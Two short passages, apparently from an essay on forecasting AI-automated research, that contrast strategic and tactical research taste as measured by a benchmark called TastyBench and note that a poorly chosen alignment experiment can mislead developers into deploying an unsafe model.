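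*TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. A task with a fixed goal and a score mostly tests tactical taste. Judging whether alignment research is broad enough takes strategic taste, so an AI could be far better than people at improving a given method but no better at noticing which problem everyone has neglected.

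Finally, in the forecasting model, taste is always positive, so even a poorly chosen experiment adds a little progress. This simplification is reasonable for capabilities research, where a bad experiment mostly wastes compute. But in alignment research, a badly chosen experiment can do harm if a developer deploys an unsafe model because the result was reassuring.
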